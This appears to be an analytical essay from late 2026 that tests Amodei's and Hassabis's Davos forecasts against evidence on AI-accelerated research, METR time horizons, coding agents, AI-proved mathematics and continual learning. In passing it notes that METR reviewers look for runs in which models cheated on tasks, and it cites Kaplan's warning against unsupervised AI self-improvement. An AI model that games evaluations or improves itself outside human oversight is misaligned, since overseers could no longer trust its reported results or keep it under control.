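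Anthropic also reported that AI was speeding up its research, though the public version of its August report said "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of research speed caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing, where a company has less freedom to exaggerate than in an interview, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

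These figures allow a second, rough check of the Paris test. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it was adding about 80% to the pace of progress, well within Amodei's range of 50% to 100%. If so, the effect was as large as he predicted but came about ten months late. At METR's low figure of 1.3, AI would be adding only about 24%, still below that range. Neither figure exactly measures total factor productivity, because Anthropic's other inputs were also growing.

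### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

The most serious objection to the loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a company can run only as many experiments as it has chips for.

How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for scarce chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Greenblatt in which

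software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In this model, with the same number of chips, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times faster. The returns shrink, but the speedup has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law, so a limited supply of chips slows the loop without stopping it.

That seems a fair reply to the strongest version of the objection. Researchers with plenty of AI labour can choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and catch errors before they waste a training run. They can also make the code more efficient, so the same chips run more experiments. Anthropic's 52-fold result shows this on a small scale, although the starting code was evidently slow. The formula is still an assumption, and it is least reliable at the extremes. Some results appear only in large models,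 so researchers with only a few chips cannot find them, however clever they are.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same kind of model to estimate how much AI must already be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If software provides about 60% of the usual progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to advance about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so she squares this range and finds that researchers would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

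The agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff's is weaker evidence than it appears, because she assumes that Anthropic did not increase its experiment compute faster than before. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had strong reason to increase it faster, because chips become more valuable when researchers have more ideas to test. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it did, since experiments use separate computing power. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive to explain the same progress.

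Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to less than half. In the formula above, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when both inputs grow together, and 55% of 80% is 44%. If the pace doubled, AI would be adding a little under 50% to the original pace, just short of the lowest figure Amodei had named in Paris.

A company can shift computing power to experiments from other uses or buy more with its growing revenue, but both have limits that better code does not remove. So even if the company bought chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI arguably does not deserve all the credit for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would make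 it much easier to distinguish AI's contribution from that of additional chips.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responded to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had released OpenAI's loss figures a month earlier and suggested that laboratories use such measures to pace themselves. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, as the scaling laws predict. But a falling curve doesn't show whether AI, staff or chips brought it down, and it leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan still took the prospect of AI improving itself seriously. He wrote that AI must not be left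 to do so without human oversight while so much is uncertain about how to make models do what people intend.

As of October 2026, AI development still required people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Amodei's forecast range for AI that builds its successor by itself runs from January 2027 to January 2028.

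## Has AI taken over software engineering on the schedule Amodei gave?

At Davos, Amodei guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months, between 20 July 2026 and 20 January 2027. That is much sooner than the dates for the rest of his forecast. In early December 2026, about six weeks before the end of that window, AI was writing much of the code at AI companies, but people there still decided what to build and often had to step in during longer tasks.

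### What he forecast

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei prefaces his forecast with "I think, I don't know", then says "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model "doing most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". He said only that this might happen, which no outcome can strictly refute, so the fair test is whether it happened or nearly did.

End-to-end software engineering is the whole job, from deciding what to build to testing and maintaining it. Writing code is only one part of this. In his interview with Patel three weeks after Davos, Amodei complained that people kept confusing the two, and he set out a ladder of separate claims:

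1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Companies need 90% fewer engineers.

He called the first "a very weak criterion". Nobody thinks compilers replaced programmers, even though, as Patel had just pointed out, compilers in a sense already write all the lines of software when they translate a programmer's code into machine instructions.

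The Davos forecast is about the third and fourth steps, though "most" could mean anything above half. Testing "most" would require giving a model a random sample of the tasks that engineers did before AI and counting how many it finished to a standard the engineers' employer would accept. The result would depend on whether each task counted once or in proportion to the hours it takes, because short tasks are both more common and easier. "All" is simpler to test, since one regular part of the job that still needs a person would refute it.

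Amodei told Patel that he expected "end-to-end coding" in "one or two years", or February 2027 to February 2028, which is entirely after the window he gave in Davos. In the same conversation he said that AI was "almost there for software engineering". Perhaps he expected AI to take over most of the job in 2026 and the rest in the following year or so. The two forecasts would then be compatible, but "maybe all" would never have been his main expectation.

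### The forecast of March 2025

Amodei had made a similar forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (March 2026).

Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many users of its models. He didn't say when Anthropic had passed 90%, and he remembered the forecast as eight or nine months old when it was eleven, so it is hard to tell whether it came true on time or a few months late. The original forecast wasn't limited to "some places", and it was too early for programmers in general, though roughly right about Anthropic.

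The engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code still had jobs, which included "the things around it". Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI would write all the code could therefore come true there without showing whether his Davos forecast was right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much of this work AI can do is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

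Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. In its simplest form the curve is

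P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%, which works out at *h* / 4^(1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the half-minute figure only illustrates the curve. Still, an employer who wants to stop checking an engineer's work needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

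AI time horizons rose very quickly around the time of the Davos session. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an early January interview, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, then the longest METR had measured. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that the forecast now looked much too conservative.

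The 95% confidence interval for that figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of the long ones it had to guess how much time a person would need. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's tests had therefore nearly reached the limit of what they could measure two months before Amodei's window opened.

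On 20 November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. A fair part of a senior engineer's job is designing things that colleagues will want to use. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

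Two statisticians' checks support the trend more than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, but getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a lot. The models of 2026 were already past 30 minutes, so their gains were probably real.

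### Why a long horizon doesn't mean a finished job

METR warns against reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an engineer's work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so that it can compare models fairly. It also times people who are new to the task. An engineer who knows the project may work much faster, and could finish in less than a workday what takes a newcomer 12 hours.

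Automatic scoring also makes models look better than they are, because tests can check whether a function returns the right number but not whether the next person will understand the code. In a follow-up to its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, one with 8 million lines of code. Each issue had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Whoever had solved each issue had also written tests for it, so METR could judge the agents' work both by whether it passed the tests and by whether it was good as a whole. The agents did substantially worse by the second standard.

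That trial and its follow-up used models from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. Developers probably still misjudge their own speed, though, which is a reason to discount reviews by enthusiastic users, even thorough ones. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) trying GPT-6 Astra on practical work before its launch in September 2026, and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That is more testing than most reviewers do, and it supports the "most" in Amodei's forecast better than any benchmark does. But the reviewers chose the tasks and judged the results themselves.

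Coding benchmarks suggest the same answer as the time horizons and have the same weakness. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which has longer and messier tasks, the software vendor MindStudio lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using a computer through its screen, as engineers must do to check whether a program works. The newest model in each comparison scored above 50%, but even the highest score left nearly a fifth of the tasks undone.

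### What happens on real work

OpenAI published the most useful evidence, because it measured its agents on tasks its own researchers gave them. These researchers include engineers who build research software, so much of the work is software engineering, although not typical of the profession.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments, to work on other improvements, and other teams had seen attendance fall (Fortune (2026) instead reported that several teams had stopped). Staff said that agents were very good at such troubleshooting. Troubleshooting is part of an engineer's job beyond writing code, and agents seem to have taken over some of it. High-level planning made up a minimal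 share of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention.

A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. The middle columns of the table show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two columns are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band.

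| Month (2026) | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, matching or slightly beating METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at sometimes finishing a long task alone, but only slightly better at doing so reliably. The exact minutes mean little, because two points are very few for a curve and the 80% figures are much shorter than the two-hour tasks they are based on.

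The technology writer Naam (2026) reached a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best model as of 1 September should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one Google observed (about 9 minutes). The gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold when Naam compared each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model.

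Models being worse at real work can't fully explain gaps that large. Some tasks that researchers give an agent may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. A researcher may also interrupt an agent that would have succeeded if left alone. People give harder work to better models, and OpenAI warned that this could distort its comparison between March and October. The human times also differ, since METR measures how long newcomers take, while a company has its own staff in mind. Even if these factors together account for a tenfold difference, which seems generous, the benchmarks would still overstate the reliable horizon by a factor of three or four.

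Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The second kind is ordinary, demanding software engineering. Amodei had been most confident about coding because it is a verifiable domain, one where people can check an answer quickly and easily. A program can check whether serving code runs, but learning whether the code stays fast and correct under heavy use takes longer, which may partly explain the low success rate.

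The November report also gives a rough idea of how much of the work agents were doing. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents contribute about 40% of the team's output, which is a very large change in one year but still less than half of the work.

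Outside OpenAI, the evidence is thinner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. Epoch AI is a research group, so this is only indirect evidence about software engineers.

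Users are giving AI agents bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, looks at OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The figure includes tasks whether or not Codex completed them, but people usually stop delegating work that comes back useless, so the rise is some evidence that the agents were helping.

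### "Most" and "all" in December 2026

Amodei's forecast had probably come true at Anthropic and OpenAI by the autumn of 2026, within the period he gave, if doing most of the job means producing most of the work while an engineer directs and corrects it. Agents there wrote much of the code and helped fix what broke, and at OpenAI they ran for more hours than the research staff worked. Even this weaker claim has not been measured well for the profession as a whole.

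"End to end" suggests a stronger standard, that a model takes a task and returns it finished. By that standard, "most" had not come true at OpenAI in October, when agents working without help finished fewer than half of the tasks longer than two hours. They may well have finished most tasks if the short ones count equally. If the success rates keep rising as they did from March to October, they will reach about 56% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% for four-to-eight-hour tasks by 20 January 2027. Amodei could therefore still be narrowly right about "most" at a leading laboratory, just before his deadline.

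AI was not doing "all" of software engineers' work in December 2026, and that is very unlikely to change in the remaining six weeks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and agents failed or needed help with three quarters of the tasks in one central kind of engineering. Amodei's later range for end-to-end coding, February 2027 to February 2028, is more plausible, though the nearly flat 80% horizon is a reason to expect it late in that range or afterward. Amodei insisted that how many engineers companies will then want to employ is a separate question.

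## What did Hassabis say was still missing, and is it still missing?

At Davos, Hassabis grouped coding with mathematics as work that AI would automate early, so progress in software engineering does little to show whether his forecast or Amodei's was right. His reasons for a longer timeline concerned other work: scientific answers are slow to check, AI couldn't yet come up with good questions or theories, one or two ingredients might be missing, and robots depend on hardware. By December 2026, AI had advanced in mathematics much faster than most experts expected, and it had nearly caught up with people at learning unfamiliar games. But the year's most famous results answered questions that people had asked, and scientists still had to wait for experimental results.

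### Checking the answer

Hassabis grouped the two together partly because people can verify the output, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. A chemist with a new compound or a physicist with a new prediction may have to run an experiment to check it, and he said "that will all take longer".

This matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. A computer that needs one minute to score a piece of code can score about 500,000 attempts a year, one after another. A laboratory that needs two weeks to make and test a compound can test only 26. A company can add more computers or hire more laboratories, but the computers are far cheaper.

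Slow checking can't disqualify a system from being AGI, since human scientists have to wait for their experiments too. But it slows the system's training, as well as the self-improvement loop wherever the loop depends on experiments.

In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives three reasons why mathematics came first: mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, a proof needs no equipment or real-world data, and models can learn from an enormous digital literature. AI companies therefore prioritized mathematics over fields that lack one of these features, so its lead also reflects where they spent their money. In October, Tao still saw a "stark contrast" between AI's performance in mathematics and its performance on tasks that are subjective, short of data or dependent on the real world.

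AI would overcome this obstacle if it could predict the results of most experiments well enough that scientists could skip them. Hassabis's AlphaFold did this for the shapes of proteins. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that most people had expected the problem to take another 10 or 20 years because there was too little data. DeepMind solved it with about 150,000 known structures, which biologists had spent 50 years measuring, and then predicted some 200 million. AlphaFold is therefore a good model for other sciences only where people have already done many similar experiments and kept the results. Hassabis complained at Stanford that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now.

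Amodei expects skills that models learn on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that can't be checked. He told Patel that there was already "substantial generalization" of this kind. In the bad case he described, AI masters everything that can be verified and only some of what can't. Williams (2026) takes that case seriously in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggesting that AI models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

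Even if Amodei is right, a better chemist still has to wait for the reaction, though she can choose her experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Better models can therefore shrink this obstacle without removing it, and Tao's contrast suggests it was still large in October 2026.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics advanced quickly. Williams describes a run of results that began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly well-known problem to be settled this way. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium problems, among the most prestigious in mathematics. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*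 (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377.

OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture that month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). For many optimisation problems, computer scientists have a standard method for getting close to the best solution. The conjecture implies that getting even slightly closer is NP-hard, so almost nobody expects there to be a fast way to do it.

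Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and the answer determines how closely mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

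The proof also shows the value of quick checking. Alpöge wrote it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that it was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Nobody had to understand the proof before it was certified. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Aaronson expects it will take mathematicians years to distil the ideas.

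Physicists have no machine that can check overnight whether a theory is true. Even in mathematics, a machine checks only what somebody has formalised. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof.

This is consistent with Hassabis's remark in January that he could "definitely see" the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics. He left open how far engineering and mathematics could go towards solving the natural sciences. But the results make one of his obstacles less important for the pace of AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argued after Alpöge's announcement that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. If so, AI can speed up its own development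 for some time without being much use in a chemistry laboratory.

### Answering questions and posing them

Hassabis said at Davos that AI could solve existing problems but couldn't yet come up with the question, the theory or the hypothesis. He called this "much much harder" and the highest level of scientific creativity. Lacking this ability would delay AGI because his definition includes what the best human minds can do. An AI that needs somebody else to choose every problem also can't work alone for long, which matters if the self-improvement loop is to run without people.

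By this standard, proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, because Riemann posed the problem and the mathematician Levent Alpöge chose the line of attack. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note on the work. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's suggestions, about the length of a chain of mathematical operations, was so unexpected that he thought it would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

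OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance. According to Torres's summary, *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release, in which most results came from a single prompt. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. But when a prompt names an open problem, the model does not have to come up with the question itself.

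Still, solving problems and posing them are harder to separate than Hassabis made them sound. Solving a hard problem often requires new concepts. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof contained a completely new construction. Theoretical physicists, too, do much of their work by inventing theories to reach goals that someone else has set.

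Hassabis recognises degrees of creativity too. At Stanford he said that in 2016 AlphaGo found strategies that people had missed in more than 2,000 years of playing Go, and that there were higher levels of creativity. The proofs of 2026 seem to fall between inventing a new strategy for an old game and inventing a new game. They don't meet his standard, but they are a good reason to doubt that AI is as far from it as he thought in January.

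One reason for caution is that nobody can quickly check whether a question is good. A proof checker can verify a proof at once, but no program can identify which of a model's conjectures are worth ten years of research. The obstacle is therefore partly a harder version of the checking problem, and developers have no obvious way to train models to pose good questions by the method that worked so well for proofs.

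Some people expect training to solve this as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Mathematics* (2026), the PhD student Tiago Veríssimo predicts that AI will gain "taste" and find interesting phenomena without much difficulty. He gives no evidence, but the idea is reasonable. The literature records which questions later researchers pursued, and a developer could train a model to predict that. Such a model would learn the taste mathematicians already have, which would probably help it more with ordinary research questions than with a theory that breaks with everything before it.

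*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) treats choosing mathematical questions as a matter of will. Aaronson, who hosted the essay on his blog, describes its theme as human mathematicians' final stronghold, where they impose their own view of which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. This complicates the evidence, because if people insist on choosing the questions, few of the questions on record will come from AI, whether or not it could have chosen good ones.

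Few direct tests exist, and they mostly support Hassabis's view. Models failed METR's test of designing new AI evaluations. They did better on Anthropic's test of research judgement, but a person had already chosen the project.

### The Einstein test and the game of Go

Hassabis has proposed the Einstein test for the missing ability, in which developers give a system only the knowledge available before relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory.

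Accounts of the details differ. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes a system that learns only from what people knew up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. A Chinese article by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, sets the limit at 1901 and says the system must produce Einstein's 1905 papers without hints, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

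A system limited to work published by 1911 would have Einstein's special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone in a closed box, which became the starting point of general relativity. It would know the question and have to find the theory. A system limited to 1901 would have to find the question as well. The earlier date is therefore a better test of what Hassabis said was missing, though in one respect it demands more than Einstein achieved, because he used Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect.

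Either version would be hard to run fairly. Leading models learn from trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little training text. It might also pass because a misdated book or a later editor's preface contained the answer. Neither Kanchwala nor 程 reports that anyone has tried it.

The test also sets an extremely high bar. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed it, though they all had general intelligence. The test fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, but a system that fails it could still do the work of nearly every scientist.

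Hassabis's other example, inventing a game as beautiful as Go, avoids the problem of leaked answers because nobody knows the answer yet. A computer could play a new game against itself millions of times to test whether the game is fair and hard to master. But only people can judge whether it is beautiful, and that might take them years of play.

### Learning on the job

On stage at Davos, Hassabis didn't say what the "one or two missing ingredients" were. In a later talk that week, according to Kahn, he listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. That is more than two, so he may have thought one breakthrough would supply several of them.

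Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills from use after training. Developers normally fix a model's internal settings before releasing it. The model can still learn a good deal from its context, the text available to it during a task, but it loses what it learned when the task ends unless someone has saved it in writing.

Patel explained why this matters by describing his video editors, who learn over months what his audience likes and which trade-offs he prefers. He has tried to build AI tools for simple jobs such as finding the best clips in a transcript, and rated the results at perhaps seven out of ten. He still hires people because he can't help a model get better at the job as he could an employee. He doubted that AI would change the world very much unless models could improve this way.

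Amodei replied that AI might not need continual learning, because models already know far more than any person and can learn within their context. He compared this in-context learning to a somewhat weaker and shorter form of learning on the job. A context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thought that this knowledge and in-context learning "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses, though he allowed there might be gaps. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, so by February 2028 at the latest.

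Amodei took programming as proof that reading can replace months of experience. Users of Claude's coding tool rarely complained that the model hadn't worked at their company for a year, because it could read the whole codebase at the start of a task. Patel thought programming was a special case, since a codebase is a written record of the project and most jobs have nothing like it. Both are right about programming, but they disagree about how much of an experienced video editor's knowledge could be written down.

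Amodei proposed a longer context as one solution. Someone who read 250 words a minute, full time, for six months would get through about 16 million words, roughly 16 times the context he mentioned. That leaves out everything an editor sees and hears. Patel spoke of 10 million to 100 million tokens and said people had found that models got worse at using very long contexts. Amodei blamed this on developers who train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones. He considered the rest an engineering problem, mainly of memory, because the chips have to store intermediate results for every token.

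图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese article from June, quotes Hassabis as saying that long context does not solve long-term intelligence, and that AI agents still need memory, consolidation and a way to avoid forgetting. In neuroscience, his old field, consolidation is the process by which the brain turns recent experience into lasting memory. Forgetting is a familiar problem in AI because a model trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before.

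The evidence from 2026 fits Amodei's view better than Patel's. OpenAI's agents got much better at finishing long tasks without help between March and October, so any lack of learning on the job did not stop them from improving quickly. But they still failed or needed help with most of those tasks. A new employee who doesn't know how the office works would fail in much the same way, though the figures don't show how many of the failures had that cause.

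Part of the dispute is about definitions. Amodei asks whether AI can do Nobel-level work and earn trillions of dollars, and it may do both with long contexts and good notes. Hassabis's definition of AGI plainly includes learning from experience. A developer would meet that requirement by building a system that does a job clearly better after six months than in its first week, without anyone retraining it or rewriting its instructions.

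### Few examples, planning and consistency

Models need far more examples than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million by age 20, while leading models train on trillions. Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he traced to the AI researcher Rich Sutton: a system that learned as people do wouldn't need developers to build special practice environments to teach it Excel or a web browser.

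Amodei agreed that the difference was a real puzzle but guessed that it wouldn't matter. Evolution has already shaped people's brains, whereas a model starts with random numbers, so he placed a model's training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. He thought it fairer to compare human learning with what a trained model can pick up within its context. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen before, from which it roughly worked out the pattern.

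ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with small, unfamiliar games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra reached 100% in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

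That is a huge gain in eight months, and it is the best reason to think that one of Hassabis's missing ingredients has arrived, or nearly. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that the software around a model still matters a lot. The games are also short, so they test whether a model can learn something new within an hour or so. A model could solve all of them without remembering any the next day.

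Hassabis also told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AGI should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks. At the time, models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested for such weaknesses in November 2026 with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

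Small error rates add up. A model that gets a random 3% of answers wrong will get five in a row right about 86% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 5% of the time. An agent can catch some of its own mistakes, so its odds on a long job are usually better than that. But people almost never get such easy questions wrong, and Hassabis's AGI would surely have to answer them reliably too. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their own exam is weighted toward the worst, since they started from questions that models had struggled with.

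### World models and LeCun's stronger claim

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text. This weakness fits a view that Hassabis expressed at Davos and that Yann LeCun expressed there in a much stronger form.

LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He said that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and that they had succeeded "because language is easy", while the physical world is much harder. AI could pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but nobody had a domestic robot or a car that could drive itself anywhere.

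He thinks AI still lacks a world model, an internal model of how an environment behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. People plan by imagining what would happen if they did one thing or another. LeCun could not imagine useful agents without this ability, and he didn't believe that training on text would produce it. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, trains world models on video. The models learn to predict events at the level of objects and concepts rather than pixel by pixel.

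LeCun's claim about agents looks too strong after 2026. Agents built on language models now finish some software tasks that would take a person most of a day, and they solve unfamiliar games in which they have to predict what a move will do. Either they have learned some kind of world model or they can do without one. LeCun could answer that a software agent that can't predict what a command will do can run it, look at the result and try again, while in a kitchen or an operating theatre the first attempt may do irreversible damage. That is a fair answer, but it narrows his claim from intelligence in general to the physical world.

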